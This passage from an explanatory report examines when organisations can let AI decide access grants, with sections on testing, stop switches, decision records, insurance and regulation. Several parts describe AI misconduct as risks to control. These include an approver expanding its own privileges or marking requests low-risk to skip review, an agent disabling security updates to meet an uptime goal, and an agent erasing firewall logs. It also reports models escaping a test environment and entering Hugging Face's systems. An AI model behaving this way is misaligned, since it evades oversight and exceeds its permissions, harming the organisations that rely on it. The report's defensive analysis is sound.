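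For administrator rights, by contrast, the AI should stay at the advisory level, or at most create the account after a person has approved that exact role. By the earlier estimate, it would need about 1.5 million error-free grants before it could be given the power to create administrator accounts. Limits also help less here, because an administrator may be able to remove them, switch off the logs or change the AI's own instructions. The AI can still check for conflicts with separation of duties, propose a narrower role and set an end date.

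### Which decisions should move first?

Autonomy should begin with removing dormant access and briefly containing single workstations. Mistakes in either are usually easy to undo, and people tend to complain about them. Removing access also limits the damage from later mistakes, because each unneeded entitlement the AI removes leaves less for an attacker to use.

The AI can next be allowed to grant access to practice data and other harmless resources, and then to narrow views of sensitive data. It has to qualify for each step separately, because a thousand correct removals show that it can recognise unused access but are very little evidence that it would detect a false reason for requesting access.

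New requests often take up most of approvers' time, so a company may want to automate them first. Their high volume is a good reason to begin shadow mode early, because it makes evidence easier to collect. It doesn't justify skipping stages, because a bad system handling more requests also makes more wrong grants before anyone notices.

### Losing the skill to judge exceptions

Under conditional autonomy, the database's owner sees only the requests that the AI can't decide. These are the hardest ones, and she no longer gets to practise on easier ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the better an automated system is, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The problem may be worse for the owner's successor, who will never have learned what a normal request looks like.

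Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how this can happen even when managers plan sensibly. In their model, a company decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. With a mediocre automated checker, the company catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the company catches 99.3% of errors but stops paying for practice, so it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real company.

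Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous bowel growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so the patients in the two periods may have differed.

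Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI and found no loss of skill. The share of procedures in which the experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 27.2%. But the study was too small to rule out a fall to about 23%, so it doesn't contradict the Polish result. The doctors in both studies also kept doing the whole procedure themselves, so they lost much less practice than an owner who no longer sees routine requests.

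How much this matters depends on how skilled the reviewers were. Managers who approve nearly everything in an access review have little skill to lose, while the owner has more because she knows what the data is for. She may also pay closer attention when only doubtful requests reach her, as Yan's participants seemed to when bad actions were common.

Other industries require practice. Gan and Gan point out that a US airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and that a reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. The company could have the owner decide a random 10% of the routine requests, with the AI's answers hidden and a few planted requests among them. That is about 20 requests a month, or $200 of her time, and it would also let the company regularly compare her decisions with the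 AI's.

If the AI fails before she is back in practice, she can refuse access more readily. In Gan and Gan's model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises the share of errors caught at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. For the customer database, where a wrong grant does far more harm than a wrong denial, the extra false alarms are easily worth accepting for a few weeks.

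## What must an organisation have in place before it delegates?

Before an organisation lets AI decide access alone, it needs an independent tester, someone with the authority to stop the system at any hour, technical limits that hold when the system fails, and a record of each decision detailed enough to show months later why access was wrongly granted. Even a system that catches all 295 planted requests can be unsafe if the personnel records it reads are out of date or nobody on duty has the authority to switch it off.

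### Who does what

For the customer database, the company has six jobs to fill:

| Job | Who might do it | What goes wrong if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | The head of customer data | Nobody decides how many wrong grants are tolerable |
| Own the resource | The database's owner | Nobody who knows the data decides who needs it |
| Write the policy | The access team, with the owner's agreement | The model fills the gaps by guessing |
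| Run the AI system | Engineers, or the supplier | Data feeds and updates fail unnoticed |
| Test it independently | Someone outside those teams | The people who want it to pass grade it |
| Stop it | Whoever is on duty in the SOC | Wrong grants continue until morning |

One person can hold several of these jobs. The owner can write the policy, and in a small company she may also accept the risk as the "accountable person" in the autonomy matrix. That works as long as she would suffer if access were wrongly granted and isn't rewarded only for faster approvals.

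The engineers who run the AI should not be able to install any policy change until the owner has approved it. Otherwise, an engineer could loosen the rule on who may read the database, request access, and put the rule back afterwards, and the AI would have followed the policy throughout.

Whoever tests the AI's access decisions should not report to the people who run the AI or to anyone whose bonus depends on the savings from using it. Few people complain when access is wrongly granted, so a lenient test could go unchallenged for months.

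Stopping the AI should take less authority than restarting it. Any analyst on duty should be able to stop it without calling the head of customer data. Only the head of customer data can restart it, after the tester has looked into the problem. With about ten requests a day and $50 of lost work for each, a mistaken one-day stop costs around $500, while one wrong grant of even the narrow view of the data costs $5,000.

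A company therefore needs at least three separate parties: the owner, the system's operator and a tester. A firm of 20 people could hire the tester for a few days and give the stop switch to the security company that watches its systems at night. If that costs too much, the firm should keep its human approver.

### How banks test their models

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance for US banks on independent model testing with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. Whoever tests an AI's access decisions needs that standing too, so that engineers can't ignore the findings.

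A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validation, but it should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The validator examines the model's design, compares its outputs with real outcomes and checks that it keeps working.

Examining the design can reveal problems that an accuracy score would not. For example, an AI approver that receives only job titles and training records can't tell whether a support employee needs customer names to explain failed refunds. Comparing decisions with outcomes is harder for access than for loans, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, but a company may never learn which access requests it wrongly approved. Its tester therefore has to investigate a sample of decisions and submit test requests that should be refused.

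Banks' internal auditors generally check whether the validator's testing was rigorous rather than repeat the tests. For an AI approver, an auditor might ask which planted requests the AI missed and what the company changed as a result.

The guidance is a limited precedent because it isn't binding, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new. It could apply to a statistical risk score but not to a language model that reads justifications for access. The Federal Reserve and its partners also based it on supervisory experience and industry feedback, so it is better evidence of how to organise testing than of how many bad models testing catches.

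In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, published a framework to help bank examiners assess the newer systems. In it, the OCC (2026) ties controls to the damage a system could do, whatever its technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text. By the same reasoning, an old script that creates administrator accounts needs tighter control than a leading model that summarises access requests. This framework isn't enforceable either, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it lets the independence of checks vary with the possible consequences. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.)

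### Accurate records

An AI approver can apply the right rule to the wrong facts. The personnel system may still list someone as support staff after she has left, or somebody may have labelled a table of card numbers as practice data. For the narrow view of customer records, the company can tolerate a wrong-grant rate of about 0.2%. If 1% of requests rest on a wrong record, and one in five of those leads to a wrong grant, bad records alone bring the rate to 0.2%, leaving no room for other errors.

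The company can ask managers to confirm 300 randomly chosen personnel entries. If they find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The owner of each database should check its sensitivity labels in the same way.

The company also needs a list of its AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *agentic AI security requires human oversight* (2026), Jon Oltsik, an analyst at theCUBE Research, said at the Black Hat conference that organisations have to know which agents exist and what they interact with before they can govern them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, refusing access to any agent that isn't on it, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running.

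### Limits on the AI system itself

The AI approver needs its own identity and cryptographic keys. If it uses an administrator's account, no one can tell from the logs which of them granted access, and revoking the AI's access would also lock out the administrator.

Those keys should not last long. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share, and use them to impersonate a trusted agent. It recommends credentials that expire when the job is done. For instance, the AI could receive permission to create one entitlement for one account within the next five minutes. The entitlements it creates should also be short-lived.

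The AI must also be unable to change its own privileges. This is harder to ensure for an access system than for most agents, because the system's job is to grant privileges. Even if it can't edit its own account, it might add that account to a group with wider access, assign a role to another agent it controls, or give another account permission to rewrite the policy that limits it. The enforcement point should block all such changes, whoever requests them.

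An AI system can cause this kind of trouble without being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An AI approver with a target for shorter waiting times could likewise grant wider privileges to meet it.

The fixed policy around the model should also specify which requests go to a person. The owner should set the risk label, because if the AI can label a request "low-risk" and low-risk requests skip the owner, the AI controls when a person checks its work.

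### Stopping the system and working without it

The organisation should be able to stop the AI without its cooperation. A faulty or manipulated model may ignore an instruction to stop granting access, but it can't grant any more once an analyst disables its account at the enforcement point. A separate switch should suspend the access it has already granted. The analyst may prefer to leave that access in place, because suspending the 13 or so active grants would interrupt people who are probably doing legitimate work.

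Under the OCC's framework, a person who monitors an AI system needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An analyst who gets an alert at night but can't sign in to the control panel has the authority to stop the system but no way to do it. The company should therefore run unannounced drills and time how long it takes to stop the system. If the system is limited to five access grants an hour, taking an hour to stop it could allow five more.

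When the AI is switched off, new access requests can wait for the owner. Containment needs a different fallback because an attacker may remain connected, so the off switch should also alert an analyst immediately. In either case, the engineers should keep an earlier version that they know works and can restore.

The company also needs a way to get into its systems when the AI, its supplier or the normal sign-in service is down. It can keep two emergency administrator accounts that don't need the AI's approval and are exempt from automatic lockouts, since an event like the Entra lockouts could otherwise disable them too. It can store the hardware keys for these accounts in separate safes and set up an alarm that alerts the SOC whenever somebody signs in with one.

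The organisation should test its emergency access accounts every few months, because otherwise people tend to discover an expired key during the emergency. Someone outside the access team should review each use. If staff use the accounts every week, they are probably getting around a slow approval process.

### The decision record

Suppose an employee moves from customer support to sales on Monday. On Tuesday he asks for the narrow view of the customer database, which only support staff may have, and the AI wrongly grants it. This is what the system should have stored:

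| Field | What it contains | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The account, the access wanted, the full justification and the time | Failed-refund records, "to finish a customer's case", Tuesday 14:12 |
| Data consulted | A copy of each fact, with its source and age | Department: support. Training: current. Both copied from the personnel system on Sunday at 23:00 |
| Policy and model version | The exact policy, model and instructions in use | Policy 12, model 4.1, instructions 7 |
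| Decision | What the AI proposed and what the enforcement point did | AI proposed a grant, policy check passed, access opened at 14:13 |
| Reason | The deciding facts, from a fixed list, and separately the model's own explanation | Support staff, current training, refund work |
| Expiry | When access should end and when it did end | Thursday 14:13, on time |
| Later correction | Who found a mistake, when, and what they did | Empty until somebody finds one |

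The system has to store a copy of each fact the AI used, not a link to it. If an employee has moved to sales by the time anyone investigates, a link to the personnel system would show the new department and make the AI's decision look inexplicable. Corrections should be added as new entries that leave the original unchanged.

The AI should not be able to write to this record directly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping agents away from logs they could alter. It describes an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. For access decisions, a separate logging service should collect the AI's answer and the enforcement point's action.

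### Reconstructing the wrong grant

Three weeks later, the employee's grant turns up in the random sample of grants that the company investigates. The database's log shows that he opened 500 records a day, the maximum, and his manager says he was already in sales. The auditor can now work out what happened:

1. She compares the stored facts with the personnel system's history. HR entered the move on Monday at 09:00, but on Tuesday afternoon the AI was still using Sunday's copy.
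2. She reruns the request 20 times with everything as it was. The AI grants it every time, so the decision was not a fluke.
3. She changes the department to "sales" and runs it again. The fixed policy blocks the grant, which means that the policy would have worked with the right data.
4. She searches for other decisions that used Sunday's copy after it went out of date. There are 20 more grants, and two of them also went to people who had changed jobs.
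5. She records the corrections. The engineers add a fixed rule that blocks all grants when the personnel data is more than 24 hours old.

Other results would have pointed to other causes. If the AI had granted the request in 12 of the 20 reruns and refused it in the other eight, the model would have been inconsistent, and the request should have gone to the owner. If the justification had contained instructions to the model, the auditor would have suspected prompt injection. If the enforcement point had opened more access than the AI proposed, the fault would have been in ordinary software.

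This record would help Francis defend a decision to an auditor without relying on the model's own explanation. But the auditor can rerun the request only if the supplier has kept the old model.

### Appeals

People need a way to appeal once the AI can refuse requests or remove access on its own. As long as the owner decides every request that the AI doesn't grant, the AI can't wrongly refuse anyone.

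Appeals should go to a person who can overrule the AI, with a deadline of perhaps half a working day. That person should read the request before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI plans to remove unused access, it should warn the holder a week or so ahead, so that most mistakes never need an appeal. There is no time for a warning before containment, so someone in the SOC has to be available to restore accounts quickly.

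Attackers can appeal too, so the reviewer should confirm the appellant's explanation through a separate channel, and appeals should count towards the limit on how many requests one account can make.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of the AI's accuracy. Suppose it refuses 30 requests in a month, 12 people appeal and the reviewer overturns six refusals. At least 20% of the refusals were wrong, but the company doesn't know how many of the 18 unchallenged refusals were also wrong. It should investigate some of those as well.

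### A run of wrong decisions

If a company investigates 20 of the 200 grants the AI makes each month, finding a single wrong one is a good reason to return the AI to supervised autonomy while the tester investigates. If the true rate of wrong grants were 0.2%, the company would find one or more in only about 4% of months.

If several wrong decisions share a cause, the analyst should use both switches. The auditor can then search the decision records for everything that used the same model version, policy version or copy of the data. This is much faster than rechecking every grant, and it finds mistakes that nobody has reported. The owner should check what people did with the access, since the company may have a legal duty to tell affected customers.

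After the cause of a mistake is repaired and before the system restarts, the tester should send it new planted requests that would have triggered the original mistake. The tester should also resend some of the old ones in case the repair broke something else.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace the model behind an AI approver without changing anything the company can see. The contract should require notice of a replacement, perhaps 30 days, and let the company stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. The same terms should cover changes to the supplier's hidden instructions and safety filters, which can affect decisions as much as a new model does.

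The Federal Reserve and its partners accept that a supplier might not reveal its code or data, but still expect banks to validate the product. A company can also test a new version of an AI approver without seeing its code or data. It first runs the 295 planted requests, which the supplier should never see, through the new version. This takes little effort because the company already knows the right answers. It then runs the new version in shadow mode for the rest of the notice period and investigates the live requests on which the two versions disagree.

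Some suppliers update their models continuously and won't keep old versions available. In that case, the company can run the same small set of test requests every night and return the AI to supervised autonomy if any answer changes. This test will miss subtle changes, so continuously updated models are a poor choice for granting access to sensitive data.

### Who pays for a wrong grant?

If an AI approver gives a thief access to the customer database and the thief copies it, the customers will probably claim against the company, since it held their data and chose the system. The company can then try to recover any compensation it pays from the system's supplier or its own insurer.

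Suppliers often cap what they will pay for a customer's losses. If the cap is one year's fees of $100,000 and a rare, disastrous theft costs the company $40 million, the supplier would pay 0.25% of the loss. A much higher cap may be impossible to negotiate, so the company may get more value from promises that help it prevent or investigate losses, such as notice of changes, access to old versions and prompt warning of security problems.

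The contract should also divide responsibility by cause. The supplier should pay, up to the cap, for a loss caused by changing the model without notice. If the cause was the company's own out-of-date personnel data, as in the example, the company should bear the loss. The decision record can help to establish the cause.

Insurance cover for access wrongly granted by an AI is less predictable. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that most cyber policies were written with a specific security event in mind, such as unauthorised access by an employee who steals data. An AI's mistake doesn't fit that description well. If a thief used access the AI had granted, the insurer could argue that the company's own system authorised it, and the company could reply that the thief had no right to use the account. If the AI gave access to an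 honest employee who then lost the data, it is doubtful whether there was a security event.

*One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL has named four ways AI can cause a loss, which are covered by different insurance policies. Two of them are an AI-related data breach and a defective output that harms someone else. If an AI wrongly grants access and exposes customer records, that could be both, and AXA XL doesn't specify which policy would pay for either.

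The research organisation RAND examined insurers' filings and found three approaches, described by Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*:

- Some insurers exclude AI losses. Berkley's exclusion for specialty policies covers any use of AI. Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but RAND has no data on how many insurers adopted them.
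- Some insurers cover particular AI losses. Munich Re covers models that perform worse than expected. Coalition covers AI-related failures of computer security, which may not include every bad decision by an AI approver.
- The largest group's policies don't mention AI. A company with such a policy may be covered, but it is more likely to end up in a dispute.

The courts have offered little guidance so far. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concern intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

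The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that existing liability policies already cover AI liability, and they expect specialised AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes the opposite view of this trend, because agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability. Abraham and Sharkey may be right about the market as a whole, but an individual company's policy still might not pay.

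The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover by revising definitions as well as by adding an obvious AI exclusion, and advises reading all parts of a policy together. The company should also describe to its insurer a case where access is wrongly granted, and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would cover the loss. If the answer is no, the company should include the full loss in *G*, and it needs more evidence before it removes the approver.

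### How many organisations are ready?

The evidence on whether organisations have these safeguards in place is indirect. Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that the problem is manageable with the right strategy, people and technology, but that he doesn't think many companies are taking that approach, which is one analyst's impression. A survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that few developers log or audit what their coding agents do. Without a log, nobody can reconstruct how access was wrongly granted. The survey didn't cover whether organisations had an independent tester or a working stop switch for AI that grants access.

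Banks have more reason than most organisations to prepare, because US regulators have begun asking about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions that examiners may ask and documents they may request (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

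## What do laws, standards and government guidance say?

None of the main laws and standards on AI or access control bans all access decisions made without human approval. The strictest text, a guide from six government agencies, advises keeping AI agents away from sensitive tasks, but it is not binding. Most of the binding rules are older than AI agents. They require companies to authorise and review access, protect data and let people challenge important decisions, but they differ on whether a person must approve anything first.

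### The six-agency guide

In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The guide mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it largely doesn't apply to statistical models that score sign-ins.

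The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker makes use of its access |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the agent checks permissions only once |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or follows an attacker's instructions |
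| Structural | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others that rely on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which person, agent or design choice caused a decision |

The guide recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that limit, an AI system could grant access to practice data by itself, but it could not grant even limited access to customer records. A company that let AI grant access to customer records, relying on its own tests and caps, would go against the advice of six agencies. It may have good reasons, but it should write them down before an incident, because a regulator or a court may ask for them afterwards.

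The agencies are cautious partly because tests of agents are still poor. They write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This reason is less convincing for an approver that only grants or refuses one kind of access, because it is easier to test than a general agent.

The guide also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all. For example, if every entitlement to a database expires after 14 days, a company may not need an AI system to review old ones.

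The guide recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. An access decision with moderate stakes could therefore go ahead without human approval. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and the guide does not say how different the agents should be. It also does not define "moderate".

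This scale is hard to reconcile with the limit to low-risk tasks, since an agent that kept to such tasks would never take a high-stakes action. The limit probably applies to the tasks a company assigns, and the scale to riskier actions that come up along the way. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent from moving on to riskier work on its own. They say designers or operators must decide which actions need human approval, and their examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. Opening a customer database is not among the examples, but it meets the agencies' general test because the impact is high and copying data cannot be undone.

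The guide also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent gains independence in stages and loses it after failures. It gives no thresholds for these changes, so each company has to set its own error limits.

The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. If an agent passes authority to another agent, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. These rules are sound, but they don't cover an AI approver's main task, changing other people's privileges. Only the low-risk limit and the approval scale restrict that.

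### Agents that defend networks

An agent that contains attacks needs the power to disable accounts and isolate machines across a company. That is not a low-risk task, so the guide, taken literally, would rule out much of the containment that security teams want to automate.

The Australian Signals Directorate is more permissive in its separate guide to AI in cyber defence. It says AI can help during a surge of incidents by running several response plans at once, "at machine speed", while people oversee high-impact decisions. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible.

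But the same list recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Disabling an account changes its state, and it can also be narrow, preapproved and reversible, so the two recommendations conflict unless a person can give approval in advance by signing off a response plan. The guide separately suggests that AI should propose actions in uncertain cases and leave the choice to human responders. On this reading, software could isolate one laptop at night under a plan the security team had already approved, but would have to contact someone for approval before cutting off the payments server.

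In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed the subject again after an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark that measures hacking ability. To get the solution, the models broke out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models.

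OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in released products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released product would do this. But it shows that a model capable of defending a network may also be capable of getting around the limits placed on the model. The enforcement point around an AI approver therefore has to withstand the approver as well as outside attackers.

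The agency still called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, and to require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. This is a little looser than the May guide, which said organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, although its conclusion also describes such tasks as a starting point.

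Neither text says what evidence would show that assurance had matured. For containment, reversibility is a more useful test than the label "low-risk", because an agent can have considerable power but use it only in ways people can undo.

### NIST's frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Its four headings for managing AI risk are govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it define who oversees an AI system and who can switch it off. But they also decide how much risk to accept, so the framework permits access decisions without prior human approval. In principle, a company could follow it and still let AI create administrator accounts alone, if managers had assessed and accepted the risk. According to AlgeriaTech, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, such as energy and healthcare.

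NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject, but it is still a preliminary draft, published in December 2025. It adds AI to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. An AI system that decides access could fall under the first two, because it is both a target and a security tool.

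NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes raised there, including ideas for more specific guidance and the need for consistent terms. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", so there is no final version to comply with.

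The page's title uses "SI" for AI because of a September 2026 White House order. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may come to use the voluntary profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. If so, the profile could matter a great deal after a breach, but the prediction comes from a firm that sells compliance advice.

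NIST's work on the identity of AI agents is at an even earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk, reports that NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. It still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

In the meantime, NIST published a blog post in August, *Back to the Future*, which gives much the same advice as the six agencies on agents' identities and credentials. It also warns that agents that ask for approval too often train people to click "allow", and compares this to attackers sending a user repeated sign-in prompts until the user accepts one. It adds that there may be no standards for this problem yet, and mentions the idea of an approved "flight plan", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. NIST published a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent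 Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October.

This warning is compatible with the six-agency guide, which reserves human approval mainly for high-impact actions. Together they suggest asking people for approval rarely, and only for important decisions.

Unlike these frameworks, NIST's catalogue of security controls is binding on US federal agencies. It requires named people or roles to approve new accounts. It also encourages agencies to automate account management, but it doesn't say that a model can fill the approving role, so an agency would be wise to assume that it can't. NIST is working on versions of these controls for AI systems, which may settle the question.

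### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Following it is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it. An organisation can hire an independent body to certify that it meets the standard.

A certificate shows that the organisation has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects problems. This is useful evidence about a supplier, because a company with no process for assessing a new model is unlikely to warn its customers properly when it changes models.

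An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular model makes good decisions. The standard sets no maximum rate of wrong grants and doesn't require a person to approve access beforehand. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a supplier could hold one for its customer service chatbot and sell an access approver that the auditor never looked at. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the supplier applied, and still test the approver with its own planted requests.

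### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. It does not list deciding which employees may open a company database, so the Act does not require a person to approve such decisions.

Some security systems come close to the list, though:

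- **Critical infrastructure.** AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk. But the Act's introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.
- **Biometrics.** Remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is high-risk. A face scan that only confirms that an employee is who she claims to be is not.
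- **Staff monitoring.** AI that monitors and evaluates the performance and behaviour of workers is high-risk.

The third item is the most likely to surprise companies. An access system might give each employee a risk score, based on working hours, downloads and messages, and use it to remove access. If managers also use the scores to judge staff, the system starts to resemble the monitoring in Annex III, even if the company calls it security. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. A system that uses only the request, the job title and the training record is much less likely to fall under Annex III.

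Even a high-risk system does not normally need human approval for each decision. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act requires human confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually verify the match. The independent level of autonomy can therefore be lawful for other high-risk systems, provided that the people who oversee them have real power to intervene.

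An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on that date. A company whose system might be high-risk should check the published amendment before relying on the extra 16 months.

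### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can restrict automated refusals whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

For most access requests, the effect is too small. The support employee's lost time and a few late refunds probably don't compare with the GDPR's examples, which are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

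A lockout that stops somebody from earning a living is different because it can significantly affect them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. It found that the decisions significantly affected the drivers and were solely automated, because the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. A bank customer who loses access to her money, or a contractor who can't work until his account is restored, could make a similar argument.

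Guidance from EU data protection authorities says that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and does more than make a token gesture. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company whose managers accept nearly every AI recommendation to remove access may therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a person approves each one.

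Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a poor basis for decisions about employees, who can rarely refuse their employer freely. The GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for which a law might authorise such decisions, but a company still needs an actual law that does so. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

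Article 22 is therefore compatible with automatic containment in many cases, if someone is available afterwards to hear the appeal. An appeal is of little use if it is delayed too long, for example when a driver is locked out on Friday night and the appeal line doesn't open until Monday.

The UK has moved away from this approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

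Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects against wrong denials. Wrong grants fall under the GDPR's separate requirement that organisations protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk. If an AI approver lets a thief copy the customer database, the regulator will ask whether relying on that approver was appropriate. The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate, but records of planted requests and daily caps would be much better evidence that it was appropriate than a supplier's marketing claims.

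### Financial and audit rules

Financial rules are more specific about access than AI laws are. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies through contracts to businesses that handle card data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. New York's financial regulator has a cybersecurity regulation, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers financial reporting by companies listed in the United States.

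| Rule | New access | Existing access |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Authorised personnel approve the privileges | Review of user accounts at least every six months, with management confirming that access is still appropriate |
| DORA and its technical rules | The firm assigns responsibility for granting access and applies least privilege | Review every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and every year for others |
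| New York regulation | Access only as the job requires | Review at least once a year |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No set procedure | No set interval |

PCI DSS is the hardest to reconcile with full autonomy. It requires "authorised personnel" to approve access, which means people, so an AI system that grants access to card numbers by its own judgement doesn't meet the ordinary requirement. A company could argue that a manager approved the access in advance by writing a rule, such as "refund analysts may read the refunds table". That argument works when the rule alone determines who gets access, but not when a model decides whether somebody's explanation is good enough. PCI DSS lets some companies meet the objective of a requirement in another way, if an assessor tests the alternative. A company that wants to use an AI approver should discuss this option with an assessor before switching it on.

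Similarly, under the review requirement, software can collect the evidence and remove dormant access without anyone's approval, but a manager must vouch for any access that remains.

DORA and the New York regulation don't clearly require a human decision on each access request. But DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for its technology risk, so the board remains responsible even when a model makes the decision.

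Periodic reviews are less useful when access is granted for short periods. With the support team's 200 two-week grants a month, a review every six months would cover only the 93 or so grants still active, or 8% of the 1,200 made since the last review. The company could pass that review even if its AI system had been granting access wrongly for months. It also needs to investigate a random sample of expired grants, which none of these four rules explicitly requires.

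Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion. If one of those controls is that the ledger's owner approves all access to it, having AI approve access instead changes the control, and the company has to show that the new one works.
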